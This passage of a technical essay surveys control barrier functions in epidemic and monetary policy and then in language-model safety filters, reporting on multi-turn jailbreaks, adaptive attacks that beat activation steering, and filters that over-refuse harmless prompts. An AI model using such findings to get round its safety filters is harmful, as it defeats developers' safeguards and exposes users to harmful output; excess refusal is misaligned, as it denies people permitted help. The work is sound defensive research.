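*Safety-Critical Control of Active Interventions for COVID-19 Mitigation* (Ames, Molnár and colleagues, 2020) applied this barrier to the first wave in the United States. It estimated the strength of restrictions from mobile-phone mobility data for March to May 2020 and fitted the other parameters to confirmed cases. Its policy for limiting infections corresponds to α = γ. *Safety-Critical Control of Compartmental Epidemiological Models with Measurement Delays* (Molnár, Singletary and colleagues, 2020) refitted the model to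 data up to August, with β₀ = 0.33 and γ = 0.2 per day, and used α = γ/10. In simulation, a controller that started on 1 June kept infections below 200,000 while gradually lifting all restrictions, whereas the United States actually had a second wave that summer.

Both studies also limited the numbers of hospital patients and deaths. Restrictions affect these numbers only through infections, so the barrier has relative degree two, like the distance of a braking car. The death count can never fall, so the permitted number of infections shrinks to zero as the count approaches its limit. Stricter measures help with every limit, so the constraints cannot conflict as they did for the robot in the corridor. Molnár and colleagues prove that applying the strictest measure required by any single limit satisfies them all. Their simulated policy kept hospital patients below 40,000 and deaths below 400,000.

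Ames and colleagues also computed policies for individual states. Within 30 days, Michigan could cut its restrictions to less than half their current strength. California had to keep about 80% of its restrictions, and Texas needed to tighten. In California and Texas, lifting restrictions at a steady pace led to more than twice as many deaths as the computed policy, but this is a weak comparison because the steady pace ignores the number of infections.

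Case counts arrive late because people take days to develop symptoms and get tested. The delay was 10 days in one fit and 11 in the other. In mid-March 2020, official figures showed a few thousand cases, while the model's estimate of the true number was over 100,000. A controller that acts on old data can overshoot badly. In the example above with an 11-day delay, any α over about 0.14 per day makes infections swing above and below the limit by growing amounts.

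Both studies therefore estimated the present state with a predictor, like the one for delayed actuators. If the predictor's error is bounded, a larger set remains invariant, as with the truck. But Molnár and colleagues gave the predictor the exact delay and parameter values in their simulations. The simulations show that the mathematics is consistent, but provide little evidence about how the controller would perform in a real epidemic.

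The fitted parameters were very uncertain. Ames and colleagues got good fits with an effective population anywhere from 7.5 to 330 million. They used 7.5 million for the simple model, partly because many infections go unreported, and the model predicted that all restrictions could end by mid-July. If the susceptible share and the other parameters stay the same, the time under restrictions is proportional to the population, so using 330 million would make it 44 times as long. They called this model overly simplistic and turned to the one with hospital patients and deaths for better predictions.

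According to Caltech, where Ames worked, the team posted the study early so that public health agencies could use it in their models. Both studies are simulations, and there is no published record of a government using the controller.

### Keeping inflation within a band

Central banks face a similar problem. They raise interest rates to slow inflation, but the effect is gradual, and rates that are too high cause a recession. In *Satisficing Solutions to a Monetary Policy Problem*, Krawczyk and Kim (2009) follow the economist Herbert Simon in seeking policies that are good enough rather than optimal, so they use a viability kernel. The bank in their model must keep inflation and output within bands and can change its interest rate only gradually, so the state includes the rate as well as inflation and the *output gap*, the percentage by which output exceeds its normal level.

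A smaller model with invented numbers shows what such a kernel looks like. Let π be inflation, i the interest rate and y the output gap, all in percent, and suppose that

y = 1 − (i − π), dπ/dt = 0.5y.

When the interest rate exceeds inflation by less than one point, output is above normal and inflation rises. The bank must keep inflation, π, between 1 and 3 and the deviation of output from normal, y, between −2 and 2. It can move the interest rate, i, by at most 2 points a year.

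If the output gap is positive, inflation keeps rising even while the bank raises the rate as fast as it can. Before it stops, it rises by another

−4 ln(1 − y/4) − y

points, which is 0.15 for an output gap of 1 and 0.77 for a gap of 2. This is the economy's stopping distance. With inflation at 2.3%, an interest rate of 1.3% and an output gap of 2, the economy meets every constraint but lies outside the kernel, because inflation will peak at about 3.07%. The bank should have started raising the rate earlier.

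Well inside the kernel, the bank can raise, lower or hold the rate. At the upper edge, the bank must raise the rate at full speed, even though inflation is still within the band. Krawczyk and Kim use the kernel to derive interest-rate rules without having to decide how many points of inflation are worth one point of output.

The same approach extends to larger models. In *Approximations to viability kernels*, Krawczyk, Pharo and Simpson (2011) computed approximate kernels for an economy with four state variables and limits on the exchange rate. In *Satisficing Solutions for New Zealand Monetary Policy*, a discussion paper published by the country's central bank, Krawczyk and Sethi (2007) estimated a model for New Zealand and argued that "good enough" policies are more robust than optimal ones to errors in the model, its parameters and the expected shocks. This is plausible for a policy that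 stays well away from the kernel's edge. But a margin chosen for ordinary errors may not be enough if the policy itself changes how people behave.

### The Lucas critique

The economist Robert Lucas raised this problem in 1976. Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, describes the standard model of the time as

y(t+1) = F(y(t), x(t), θ, ε(t)),

where y is the state of the economy, x is policy and ε is random shocks. The parameters θ describe how people respond, for example how much of their income they spend. Economists estimated θ from past data and then simulated new policies with θ held fixed. Lucas objected that people choose how to respond partly on the basis of what they expect policy to be. If λ describes the policy rule, the parameters are really θ(λ), and a new rule changes them.

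In one of Lucas's examples, sellers see the price of their own product but cannot tell at once whether other prices are rising too. When inflation is higher than they expected, they mistake part of it for higher demand and produce more. Suppose each percentage point of unexpected inflation raises output by 0.5%, and inflation has averaged 2%. In years when it is 4%, output is 1% above trend. Making 4% permanent would raise output only until sellers came to expect it. Output would then return to trend with inflation still at 4%, although an economist who saw only the earlier data might conclude that the gain would last.

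The same policy can have different effects depending on how long people expect it to last. Lucas calculates that a tax credit for investment can have about seven times as much effect if firms expect it to be temporary, because they hurry to invest while it lasts. People may likewise respond differently to a lockdown they expect to end in two weeks than to one with no end date, although both have the same u in the SIR model.

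Good short-term forecasts do not answer the objection. Forecasters can predict the next few months well by repeatedly adjusting θ to recent data, but this does not tell them what θ will be under a new rule. Ames and colleagues predicted 25 days of the epidemic well from data up to 5 May 2020. By Lucas's argument, this supports using the model to forecast under the policies of the time, but it is much weaker evidence of what would happen under their controller.

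Suppose that when 1% of people are infected, the rest voluntarily halve their contacts out of fear. A government that fits its model then will estimate β₀ as 0.15 instead of 0.3, and conclude that a further cut of 26% will hold infections at the limit. It announces that its controller guarantees the limit, and people stop being careful. The contact rate rises to 0.222, and infections grow by 10% a day at first. The controller responds with stricter orders. With α = 0.1, infections settle at about 2%, twice the limit. With α = 0.01, the orders tighten too little, and infections keep growing until enough people are immune.

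When the members of a system react to a safety filter K, the parameters of the dynamics depend on the filter and can be written θ(K). A proof of invariance that uses parameters measured before the filter was in use therefore doesn't establish invariance for the system with the filter running.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

In 2020, Juan Perdomo and colleagues founded a field of machine learning on the same problem and called it *performative prediction*. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's survey *Performative Prediction* (2023) gives the example of a traffic app that reports a quiet road and so fills it with cars.

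A published forecast can come true even when people react to it. Suppose an epidemic would peak at 3% of the population if officials forecast no infections, and each percentage point in the forecast makes people careful enough to lower the peak by half a point. A forecast of 2% would then lower the peak by one point, to 2%, and be correct. In the 1950s, Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon showed that a correct forecast always exists if the outcome is bounded and varies continuously with the forecast.

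Forecasters can find a forecast that comes true by using each observed peak as the next forecast. Starting from 3%, they would see peaks of 1.5%, 2.25% and 1.875%, which approach 2%. But if each point in the forecast lowered the peak by 1.5 points, the corrections would overshoot further each time. Perdomo and colleagues proved the general version for models that developers retrain on new data. Given certain conditions on how the developers measure error, retraining converges if the population reacts weakly enough to changes in the model. It converges to a *stable* model, which is the best fit to the data that its own use produces.

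A stable model can still be a bad one. If the limit on infections is 1%, a forecast of 2% can be correct while the outcome is disastrous. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves that a predictor can pass demanding tests of calibration on the outcomes it influences and still have the highest error of any model in its class.

The same can happen to a government that refits its epidemic model. After people stop being careful, it will correctly estimate β₀ as 0.3 and order a cut of 63%. The new model is stable, and its controller holds infections at 1%. But this cut is more than twice the 26% that would have been enough while people were careful, and the government cannot tell from its data that a better arrangement existed.

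### Modelling the reaction or bounding it

A control engineer can reply that people's reactions are just more dynamics to model. If the reactions follow a known pattern, the designer can add them to the state. Otherwise, the designer can treat them as a disturbance and allow for the worst case.

In some epidemic models, the transmission rate depends on the state. In Elisa Franco's 2020 "feedback SIR" model, which Ames and colleagues cite, social distancing depends on the number of infections. If people reduce their contacts by a known amount as infections rise, the designer can include that response in the barrier condition, and the filter will require only the additional reduction needed.

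If compliance fades, the model needs a state variable to track it. Let c be the largest cut in contacts that people will accept, and suppose it starts at 80% and falls by 5 percentage points a month. With infections at the 1% limit, the cut needed to stop them rising starts at 63% and falls slowly as people become immune. After almost five months, both figures are about 56%, and from then on no order can keep infections within the limit. With a limit of 2%, immunity builds up twice as fast and the required cut stays below c throughout. Without c, the model would classify the 1% limit as safe.

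The equation for c is hard to know. Compliance may fade faster if the rules seem unfair or if the government has broken earlier promises, so the rate of 5 points a month itself depends on policy. Compliance is also hard to measure. Ames and colleagues report that mobility data tracked restrictions well in spring 2020 but not in summer, when people wore masks and kept their distance instead of staying at home. Their model predicted the size of the summer peak, but only under the assumption that precautions had faded steadily, which the mobility data did not show.

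The government doesn't need such an equation if it can bound the reaction. If it assumes that β₀ could be as high as 0.3, infections stay below the limit whether or not people are careful, but the order is stricter than careful people need. *Robust Safety-Critical Control of Networked SIR Dynamics* (Samadi, 2026) develops this approach for linked populations, each with its own limit on infections. One version of the filter allows for a fixed amount of error, while another adjusts its allowance to the state of the outbreak, because measurements are relatively less accurate when there are few cases. In simulation, the second version left larger safety margins but needed stronger restrictions. Both allow for errors in the epidemic's parameters and in measurements, and the guarantees hold only while the errors stay within their assumed bounds.

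The inflation of 2021 to 2023 shows how hard it can be to choose a bound on the disturbance. In the United States, consumer price inflation rose from 1.4% in January 2021 to 9.1% in June 2022, or about 5.4 points a year. In the small model above, the largest permitted output gap accounts for only 1 point a year of that rise. The disturbance would have to be at least 4.4 points a year, and offsetting it would take an output gap of nearly −9%, far outside the band. The worst-case kernel is therefore empty if the bound is that large. A bound based on the calm decade before would have given a nonempty kernel, but its guarantee would have failed because the actual disturbance exceeded the bound.

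Inflation then fell to 3% by June 2023, while unemployment stayed below 4%. In the small model, such a fast fall would require an output gap of about −12%. Energy prices and supply problems were easing at the same time, and economists disagree about how much each factor contributed. Expectations probably helped too, since people's long-run inflation forecasts had risen much less than inflation. If so, the public's reaction made the bank's task easier, as it can when people believe the bank will return inflation to its target.

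Lucas concluded that governments should evaluate fixed rules that the public understands, because people's responses to such rules are easier to predict. Taylor (2013) called the critique constructive for this reason in his lecture *The Lucas Critique and Monetary Policy*, although many economists had taken it to mean that monetary policy could not be evaluated. A barrier filter is such a rule, since a government could publish its formula. But there are no past data for estimating how people will respond to a new rule. In August 2020, the US Federal Reserve announced that it would let inflation run moderately above 2% for a time to make up for earlier shortfalls. It had no data on how people would behave under that policy, and the pandemic makes it hard to isolate the policy's effect even in hindsight.

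Even with the wrong model, a filter might have acted sooner than the Federal Reserve did. Inflation passed 3% in April 2021, but the Federal Reserve first raised its rate in March 2022. A kernel with an upper limit of 3% would have required the fastest permitted increases almost a year earlier. Once it started, the Federal Reserve raised its rate by more than 4 points before the end of 2022, more than twice the small model's yearly maximum, so the limit on how fast a central bank can move is partly a choice.

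## Filtering the text a language model generates

A filter on a language model can treat the text written so far as the state. The dynamics are far simpler than an epidemic's, because each step only adds a piece of text to the end. A program can score the result of each possible addition before choosing one. The barrier function is the uncertain part, because someone has to decide how to score text for harm.

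Language models process and generate text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far, the model assigns every token a probability of coming next. A program picks a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

### Rejecting candidate tokens

Miyaoka and Inoue (2024), in *CBF-LLM*, put a safety filter between the probabilities and the random choice. If x is the text so far and x + t is the same text with token t added, the filter allows t only if

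h(x + t) − h(x) ≥ −αh(x), with α between 0 and 1.

The filter allows a token t only if h(x + t) is at least (1 − α)h(x). If h is 0.6 and α is 0.3, the next text has to score at least 0.42. After n tokens, h is at least (1 − α)ⁿ times its starting value, so it never becomes negative if it starts at zero or above. The tank could overflow between two readings, but this filter cannot overshoot, because it scores each candidate text in advance. With α = 1, the filter is an ordinary blocklist that rejects only tokens that would make h negative.

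The barrier function h used a small network that rates text as positive, neutral or negative. Its value was the probability of "positive" minus the larger of the other two probabilities, so the filter aimed to keep text positive, as a simple stand-in for keeping it harmless. Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters continued one sentence 100 times, by up to 30 tokens each time. At each step, the filter checked tokens from most to least probable until it had found 30 allowed ones.

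The blocklist rejected an average of 210 tokens per continuation, compared with 138 for α = 0.8 and 162 for α = 0.3. Both values of α give a stricter rule than the blocklist, but they led to fewer rejections, probably because the blocklist lets h fall almost to zero, where many of the next candidates would make it negative.

The filter sets the probability of rejected tokens to zero and scales up the rest in proportion. If the allowed tokens had 80% of the probability, each becomes 1.25 times as likely. Miyaoka and Inoue (2025), in *Control Barrier Function for Aligning Large Language Models*, proved that of all distributions that exclude the rejected tokens, this one differs least from the original, as measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence. This rescaling replaces the quadratic program used for vehicles.

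They also ran a harder test on the openings of 50 Reddit posts, chosen because the unfiltered model's continuations were not positive. Another language model rated the results from 0 to 1.

| Filter | Rejected tokens per text | Naturalness | Positiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.375 | 0.242 |
| Blocklist (α = 1) | 368 | 0.358 | 0.368 |
| α = 0.8 | 299 | 0.333 | 0.356 |
| α = 0.6 | 469 | 0.364 | 0.363 |
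| α = 0.4 | 335 | 0.347 | 0.350 |
| α = 0.2 | 575 | 0.327 | 0.385 |
| α = 0 | about 10,500 | 0.324 | 0.660 |

Here the barrier condition has little advantage over the blocklist. Only two settings reject fewer tokens than the blocklist does, and positiveness hardly changes until α reaches zero. At that setting h is not allowed to decrease, so the filter rejected about 350 tokens for each one it added, and one text ended in a string of cheerful hashtags.

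The proof requires an allowed token at every step, but Miyaoka and Inoue do not show that one always exists. The sentiment score is therefore only a candidate barrier, as the distance to the wall is for a braking vehicle.

The classifier is also a weak point because its developers trained it on whole texts, but the filter applies it to fragments such as "It is a". The filter can also reject a sentence that starts badly but ends well. A second version therefore generates three tokens at a time and scores only the result. It produced no text that the classifier rated as non-positive, whereas a method that picks the better of two candidates produced such text 30% of the time. With five candidates, that method also produced none.

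Text that always satisfies the classifier may still lack the intended meaning. One continuation that passed the 2024 blocklist contained this sentence, addressed to the future researcher: "The world is too great and your work is too tiny." The filter checked every token, so the classifier must have rated this text as positive.

### Controlling the first token

Most language models are *transformers*. A transformer represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers, and passes all the vectors through a series of layers. Each layer adds a change to every vector, partly through *attention*, which brings in information from the other tokens. After the final layer, the last token's vector determines the probability of each possible next token.

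A network whose layers each add a small change resembles the simplest way of solving a differential equation on a computer, which adds a small change at each step. Rodríguez Abella, Silvestre and colleagues (2026) explain in *Deep learning from a control vantage point* that a network with many such layers can approximate a continuous system in which depth plays the role of time.

Silvestre, Rodríguez Abella and Tabuada (2025), in *Stopping LLMs from Going Rogue*, built a barrier for such a system. The state is the set of vectors at a given depth, so it changes with depth while the model computes a single new token. They add a token in front of the prompt and use a controller to adjust its vector, whereas *BarrierSteer* (2026) and the other methods in the next section steer the model's intermediate activations. The barrier is the highest permitted toxicity score minus the score a classifier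 gives the last vector.

The first vector affects the last one only through attention, so the input u does not appear in dh/dt. The relative degree is two, as with the braking vehicle. The second-order condition multiplies u by a coefficient b, which depends on how strongly the first vector influences the last one's motion and on how the toxicity score changes with the last vector. If b is not zero, some u satisfies the condition.

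Silvestre and colleagues prove that, at any given state, almost every choice of attention weights gives the first vector enough influence. The proof requires only that the classifier be twice continuously differentiable and that its gradient be nonzero at the edge of the safe set and beyond it. They conclude that almost any suitably smooth classifier is a second-order CBF.

The result is this general because the input u has no limit. If the condition requires bu ≥ 1 and b is 0.001, the controller needs an input of at least 1,000. With unlimited braking force, the distance to a wall would likewise be a valid high-order barrier at any gain.

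Even an unlimited input has limited influence in this model. Suppose each vector has two components and lies on a circle, with the first vector at angle θ₁ and the last at angle θ₂. With the simplest attention weights, the first vector turns the last one at the rate c·sin(θ₁ − θ₂), where c is a constant. The controller can change θ₁ arbitrarily fast, but the first vector never turns the last one faster than c. If the rest of the network turns the last vector toward the toxic region faster than c, the controller cannot stop it. The influence is greatest when the two vectors are at right angles, and b is zero there.

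Every choice of weights has states where b is zero, because the first vector moves on a closed, bounded surface and its effect must reach a maximum somewhere on it. Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*, point out that "almost every" applies to each state separately. They therefore limit their guarantee to a region where b is not zero, a condition that someone has to check for each model.

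The theorem also holds whether or not the classifier is right. If someone reversed the classifier so that it gave toxic text the lowest scores, the gradients would only change sign. The proof would still hold, and the filter would keep the text toxic.

### Enforcing a margin

An ordinary barrier lets h come arbitrarily close to zero, where a small error is enough to cross the limit. Singh and colleagues use a *barrier Lyapunov function*,

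V(h) = log(h/(h − ε)),

which grows without bound as h falls to a margin ε. Their filter makes V return toward its value at a chosen target. With ε = 0.1, a target of 0.3 and their other settings, a state with h = 0.15 has to move away from the limit at a rate of about 0.10. An ordinary barrier condition would still let it move closer.

They compared the two filters on a simulated transformer with two tokens and one attention mechanism. The first two rows come from 150 runs without disturbances. For the other rows, they disturbed the input in the most harmful direction and did 40 runs at each level of disturbance.

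| Measure | Ordinary barrier | Barrier with margin |
|---|---|---|
| Median closest approach to the limit | 0.080 | 0.340 |
| Root-mean-square control effort | 0.43 | 24.2 |
| Runs that crossed the limit, disturbance up to 0.10 | 55% | 18% |
| Runs that crossed the limit, disturbance up to 0.20 | 78% | 65% |

The margin required about 56 times as much control effort. If the input is limited, the condition may have no solution, and Singh and colleagues claim no guarantee for that case. Without disturbances, neither filter let h become negative, but 1.3% of runs breached the margin guaranteed by the theorem. A plausible cause is that the simulation updates the input in steps, while the theorem applies to continuous control.

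Singh and colleagues list four features of deployed language models that the theory leaves out:

- a fixed number of separate layers instead of continuous depth;
- rounding, because computers store numbers with finite precision;
- causal masking, which lets each token use information only from earlier ones (Silvestre and colleagues say their results also hold for this case);
- random sampling of the next token.

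The theory also assumes that the controller can adjust the first vector continuously. Silvestre and colleagues report no experiments, and Singh and colleagues leave tests on a pretrained model such as GPT-2 to future work.

### A barrier over a whole conversation

A *jailbreak* is an attempt to get a model to produce content that its developers trained it to refuse. Some attackers spread a harmful request over several messages that each look innocent. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, a 2026 paper on detecting such attacks, argues that a detector must therefore consider the history of the dialogue. Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026) say in *One Turn Too Late* that commercial models with advanced guardrails remain vulnerable.

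Hu, Robey and Liu (2025), in *Steering Dialogue Dynamics for Robustness against Multi-turn Jailbreaking Attacks*, treat the whole conversation as the state. One network turns each message into a vector that represents its meaning. A second updates a state of 768 numbers after every turn. A third takes the current state and the user's next message, and predicts how a judge would rate the reply on a five-point scale of harm. The message's safety score is the probability of the likeliest safe rating minus the probability of an unsafe one, and the filter blocks messages that score at or below a threshold. (The paper uses the opposite sign.)

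The user, who may be an attacker, chooses the input, and the filter can only pass or block it. The filter has enough control authority because a chatbot that refuses everything is harmless. The barrier value of a state is the lowest score any plausible next message could get, minus the threshold. Under the theorem, the conversation stays safe if this value is positive now and after every plausible message.

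Nobody can list every plausible message, so Hu and colleagues assume in training that the messages in their recorded attacks are the worst possible ones. The theorem also relies on the learned dynamics. In use, the filter checks only the message it receives, not whether the condition holds in later turns, so this barrier is also only a candidate.

The filter was trained on attacks against GPT-3.5 and then applied to other models from 2024. The table shows the average success rate of three attack methods, with a threshold of 0.001. The last column shows refusals of prompts from a test for excessive caution.

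| Model | Attack success, unfiltered | Attack success, filtered | Refusals, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 64% | 22% | 7.8%, 7.8% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 21% | 0.4%, 2.6% |
| o1 | 50% | 19% | 3.9%, 5.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 7% | 5.2%, 7.4% |

The refusal test misses much of the usefulness that the model loses to the filter. On MMLU, a set of general-knowledge exam questions, the small Llama 3 model scored 66.0% without the filter, 64.5% with a threshold of zero and 46.7% with a threshold of 0.001. If blocked questions account for the whole drop, the stricter filter blocked about three in ten questions that the model would have answered correctly. The stricter filter also reduced average attack success from 26% to 12%, so the designer has to choose between safety and excessive caution, as with a robot.

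Raising the threshold from zero to 0.001 matters because many messages score close to zero. In one example, the conversation drifted from films about robberies toward planning a robbery. With a threshold of zero, the filter blocked a message that scored −0.0002 and passed a milder replacement that scored 0.0009. A threshold of 0.001 would have blocked both.

Miah and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, later tested the barrier on Llama 3.1 with seven attack methods. Average attack success fell only from 74.9% to 50.6%. The filter reduced one attack's success rate from 86.7% to 7.5% but another's only from 90.8% to 85.8%. They conclude that the barrier transfers to some styles of attack and not to others. Its training data does not fully explain the pattern, since the largest reduction was for an attack that was not in that data, while one that was still succeeded 60% of the time.

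The paper's own defence, TRACE, reduced the average to 14.5% but has no invariance proof. Before each reply, the model lists signs of manipulation in the conversation, weighs an innocent and a hostile reading of the user's intent, and decides whether to answer. With TRACE, the model fully answered 93.3% of harmless but sensitive prompts, compared with 87.5% with the barrier.

The comparison favours TRACE in some ways, because Miah and colleagues trained it on the model under test and on five of the seven attack methods, and ran the barrier at its more permissive threshold of zero. But with the two methods that were new to TRACE, attacks succeeded about 20% of the time against TRACE, compared with 74% and 32% against the barrier.

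Attackers react to a filter. In some of these tests, the attacking program rephrased its message after a refusal and tried again. Hu and colleagues warn that attackers may develop strategies aimed at the barrier itself, in which case recorded attacks would no longer show the worst plausible message.

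## Safe regions in a language model's activations

Most of the filters in the previous section score text. Others look inside the model while it generates each token.

A transformer's *activations* are the vectors it computes for each token at each layer. In the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, each vector has 4,096 numbers. Because of attention, the same word has different activations in a recipe and in a threat. A small network that takes activations as input can often detect a harmful response with far less computation than a second language model would need to process the text.

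To learn a safe region, researchers have the model answer many harmful requests, some disguised by known attacks. Another model labels each response as safe or unsafe. The researchers record the activations at one layer, often the twentieth, and train a classifier to predict the label from them. The classifier's score is a candidate barrier, and its decision boundary becomes the edge of the safe region. In this method, h usually denotes the activation, which is the state, and b(h) denotes the barrier.

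### A region with flat faces

Chen, As and Krause (2025), in *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, introduced the Safety Polytope, or SaP. A polytope is a region bounded by flat faces, like a cut diamond. SaP first re-encodes the activation as a longer vector z of 16,384 numbers, most of which training pushes toward zero. The safe region is where

w_k·z ≤ c_k for every face k.

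Training adjusts the numbers w_k and c_k so that safe examples satisfy every inequality with some margin and each unsafe example violates at least one. When a new activation violates an inequality, SaP searches for the nearest activation that satisfies them all, and the model continues from there.

The labels said only "safe" or "unsafe", yet some faces came to specialise. One responded mainly to kidnapping and another to bullying.

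Chen and colleagues tested SaP on three small open models. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded before and after they added it. The last column is for an attack that adapts its prompt to the model it targets.

| Model | Average of eight standard attacks | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 7.0 → 0.05 | 60 → 2 |
| Ministral 8B | 50.2 → 1.7 | 100 → 14 |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 18.5 → 0.8 | 100 → 100 |

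Scores on the MMLU exam questions hardly changed. However, Ministral's answers under many of the attacks became incoherent, and incoherent answers count as failed attacks, much as a deadlocked robot counts as safe.

A more accurate classifier did not steer better. On Llama 2, an ordinary neural network classified 97% of test examples correctly, compared with 91% for SaP. Steering with SaP cut one attack's success rate from 30% to 0.4%, but when Chen and colleagues steered with the neural network, the same attack still succeeded 27% of the time. This is probably because a classifier only has to put each example on the correct side of the boundary, while steering follows the classifier's slope to activations that were not in the training data, where its scores may be unreliable.

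SaP needed 20 to 30 faces to work well. In *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification*, Uehara, Imai and colleagues (2026) reduced this number by training a separate region for each of 14 categories of harm. They also required their encoder to preserve enough information to reconstruct the original activation. On the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, two faces were then enough for 12 of the categories, with accuracies of about 95 to 99%.

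Uehara and colleagues also tried cones in place of flat faces. An activation is unsafe if it lies within a learned angle of a cone's axis, measured from the cone's tip. At 90 degrees a cone becomes a flat face, and simple training methods tended to widen cones to that angle. Training the axis first and the angle afterwards prevented this. They tested only classification, so we can't tell from their results whether cones are better for steering.

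### Curved boundaries and a faster correction

BarrierSteer, the method of Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *BarrierSteer*, replaces the flat faces with several neural networks b₁ to b_K, usually four. Training minimises

Σ_safe Σ_k max(0, −b_k(h)) + λ Σ_unsafe max(0, min_k b_k(h) + ε).

The first sum penalises safe examples for which any barrier is negative. The second penalises unsafe examples unless at least one barrier is −ε or lower, and λ sets how much these errors count.

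The loss for a vehicle's neural barrier had a third term, for states where no allowed input could keep the barrier from falling too fast. BarrierSteer has no such term. It models the activation's motion as

dh/dt = u,

with one token per time step. Without steering, the activation would go from h_{t−1} to h_t, so the requested input is u₀ = h_t − h_{t−1}. If h_t is outside the safe region, the filter finds the input u closest to u₀ that satisfies

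∇b(h_t)·u ≥ −αb(h_t),

and replaces h_t with h_{t−1} + u. For a single barrier, this quadratic program has the solution

u = u₀ + max(0, −αb − ∇b·u₀)·∇b/‖∇b‖².

The formula makes steering fast. A correction takes 2.4 milliseconds per token, compared with 191 for SaP's search.

To use the formula with several barriers, Tran and colleagues merge them into one:

B(h) = −(1/κ) ln Σ_k exp(−κb_k(h)).

B is never higher than the lowest b_k, so B ≥ 0 guarantees that every barrier is satisfied. If two barriers have the values 0.3 and 0.5, B is 0.30 with κ = 100, almost exactly the minimum, but −0.30 with κ = 1, although neither barrier is violated.

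This matters for Tran and colleagues' test of merging, in which they trained 14 barriers for Qwen2 1.5B, one for each category of harm. The model gave harmful responses to 22.8% of test prompts without steering, 4.7% on average with a single barrier, and 0.9% with all 14 merged at κ = 0.01. At that setting, 14 barriers that all equal 1 have a merged value of about −263, so the merged region is probably far smaller than the region where every barrier is satisfied, and it may be empty. With κ between 10 and 50, where B is closer to the true minimum, the harmful rate was about 8%. The low rate at κ = 0.01 therefore probably comes from a much stronger push whenever any barrier is violated. They do not report how this push affected refusals or general ability in this test.

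### Attacks, refusals and maths

The main tests covered four small open models. Tran and colleagues trained the barriers on 320 kinds of harmful request and tested them on 80 others, using the same nine attack methods for both. The tests added a tenth, adaptive attack that optimised its prompts against the steered model. The table gives percentages before and after steering.

| Model | Standard attacks that succeeded | Adaptive attacks that succeeded | Harmless prompts refused | Grade-school maths solved |
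|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5 → 0 | 70 → 53 | 28.0 → 32.0 | 74.2 → 73.7 |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2 → 0.8 | 74 → 20 | 20.4 → 21.0 | 64.2 → 62.6 |
| Llama2-7B | 6.1 → 1.3 | 72 → 2 | 41.6 → 43.4 | 20.9 → 20.9 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9 → 0.7 | 62 → 25 | 27.6 → 29.4 | 24.9 → 13.0 |

On Gemma, BarrierSteer stopped every standard attack, but an average of 53% of adaptive attacks still worked. The standard deviation across training runs was 23 percentage points.

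Tran and colleagues' conclusion that steering preserves the models' usefulness holds for MMLU scores, which fell by less than 2 points on every model, and for maths on three of the four models. On the fourth, Qwen2, the maths score fell by almost half, to 13%. The barrier may not be the cause, since the score was the same at a tenth of the steering strength and about the same under SaP and two simpler steering methods. Some feature of the test set-up common to all the methods may lower the score, but the paper does not explain the drop.

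None of the strengths α that Tran and colleagues tested worked well on all four models. They say that their main results use α = 0.01, but their table of strengths shows that the figures for Gemma, Ministral and Llama 2 come from α = 0.1. At 0.01, adaptive attacks succeeded 73% of the time on Gemma, no less often than without steering, and 61% of the time on Ministral. On Qwen2, raising α from 0.01 to 0.1 halved the success rate of adaptive attacks to 13%, but the model then refused 60% of harmless prompts. At α = 1, the highest strength, it refused 77%, and its MMLU score fell from 55.7% to 37.8%.

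Tran and colleagues also retested SaP and got much worse results than its developers had. On Llama 2, adaptive attacks succeeded 76% of the time with SaP and 72% without it. They attribute such differences to their stricter test, which uses only kinds of request absent from the training data. If they are right, a learned region can protect well against the kinds of request it was trained on but poorly against new ones.

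### Why the guarantee is easy to satisfy

Tran and colleagues prove that their correction satisfies the barrier condition for B, so under the model dh/dt = u, an activation in the safe region stays there and one outside approaches it exponentially. They say that this is not a worst-case guarantee about text, and that a single correction may leave the activation outside the region.

When α is small, a corrected activation can remain well outside the safe region. Suppose two successive activations both have b = −0.5, and b is nearly linear between them. With α = 0.01, the correction raises the second value only to −0.495. With α = 1, it brings the activation to the edge of the region. The program also steers only after a barrier is negative, so it doesn't slow an activation that is approaching the edge from inside.

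A perfect controller would not solve the main problem. The model dh/dt = u is a single integrator, one of the passively safe systems that Kim considers poor tests of a barrier function. Kim writes about robots, not language models, so applying the criticism here is an inference. Overwriting each activation with the previous token's is the equivalent of a robot standing still. If the first activation is in the safe region, all the later ones will be too, wherever the boundary lies. The invariance theorem would hold even though the language model would probably write nonsense.

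The equation correctly allows a program to replace an activation with any numbers. But the remaining layers then process the new activation, the model picks a token, and the next activation depends on all the text so far. The equation has no drift term to represent any of this. Singh and colleagues do include the transformer's own dynamics in their equations, so they have to check that their control input has enough influence over those dynamics.

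With no drift and no limit on u, any smooth b meets the CBF condition wherever its gradient is not zero. BarrierSteer can therefore leave the third term out of its loss. Because control authority is not a difficulty here, safety depends almost entirely on whether the region matches harmful text.

A margin could compensate for small errors in a stand-in classifier. Singh and colleagues consider one whose score never differs from the intended score by more than η. If a filter keeps the stand-in's score at least ε inside the limit, the intended score stays at least ε − η inside. Using this for harmful text would require an η that holds for every possible response, which testing a finite set of responses cannot establish.

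### One label for a whole response

The training labels also make the boundary less precise. A judge labels each response as a whole, and both SaP and BarrierSteer give that label to every token in it. If a response of 200 tokens becomes harmful only in the last 50, the first 150 are still labeled unsafe.

Suppose 100 responses begin so similarly that their early activations are almost the same, and 30 of them later turn harmful. The same point then has 70 safe labels and 30 unsafe ones, so no boundary can classify them all correctly. Under BarrierSteer's loss, the point ends up inside the safe region if λ is below 70/30, or about 2.3, and the filter does nothing at the start of the 30 harmful responses. If λ is higher, the point ends up outside the safe region and the filter interferes with the 70 harmless responses.

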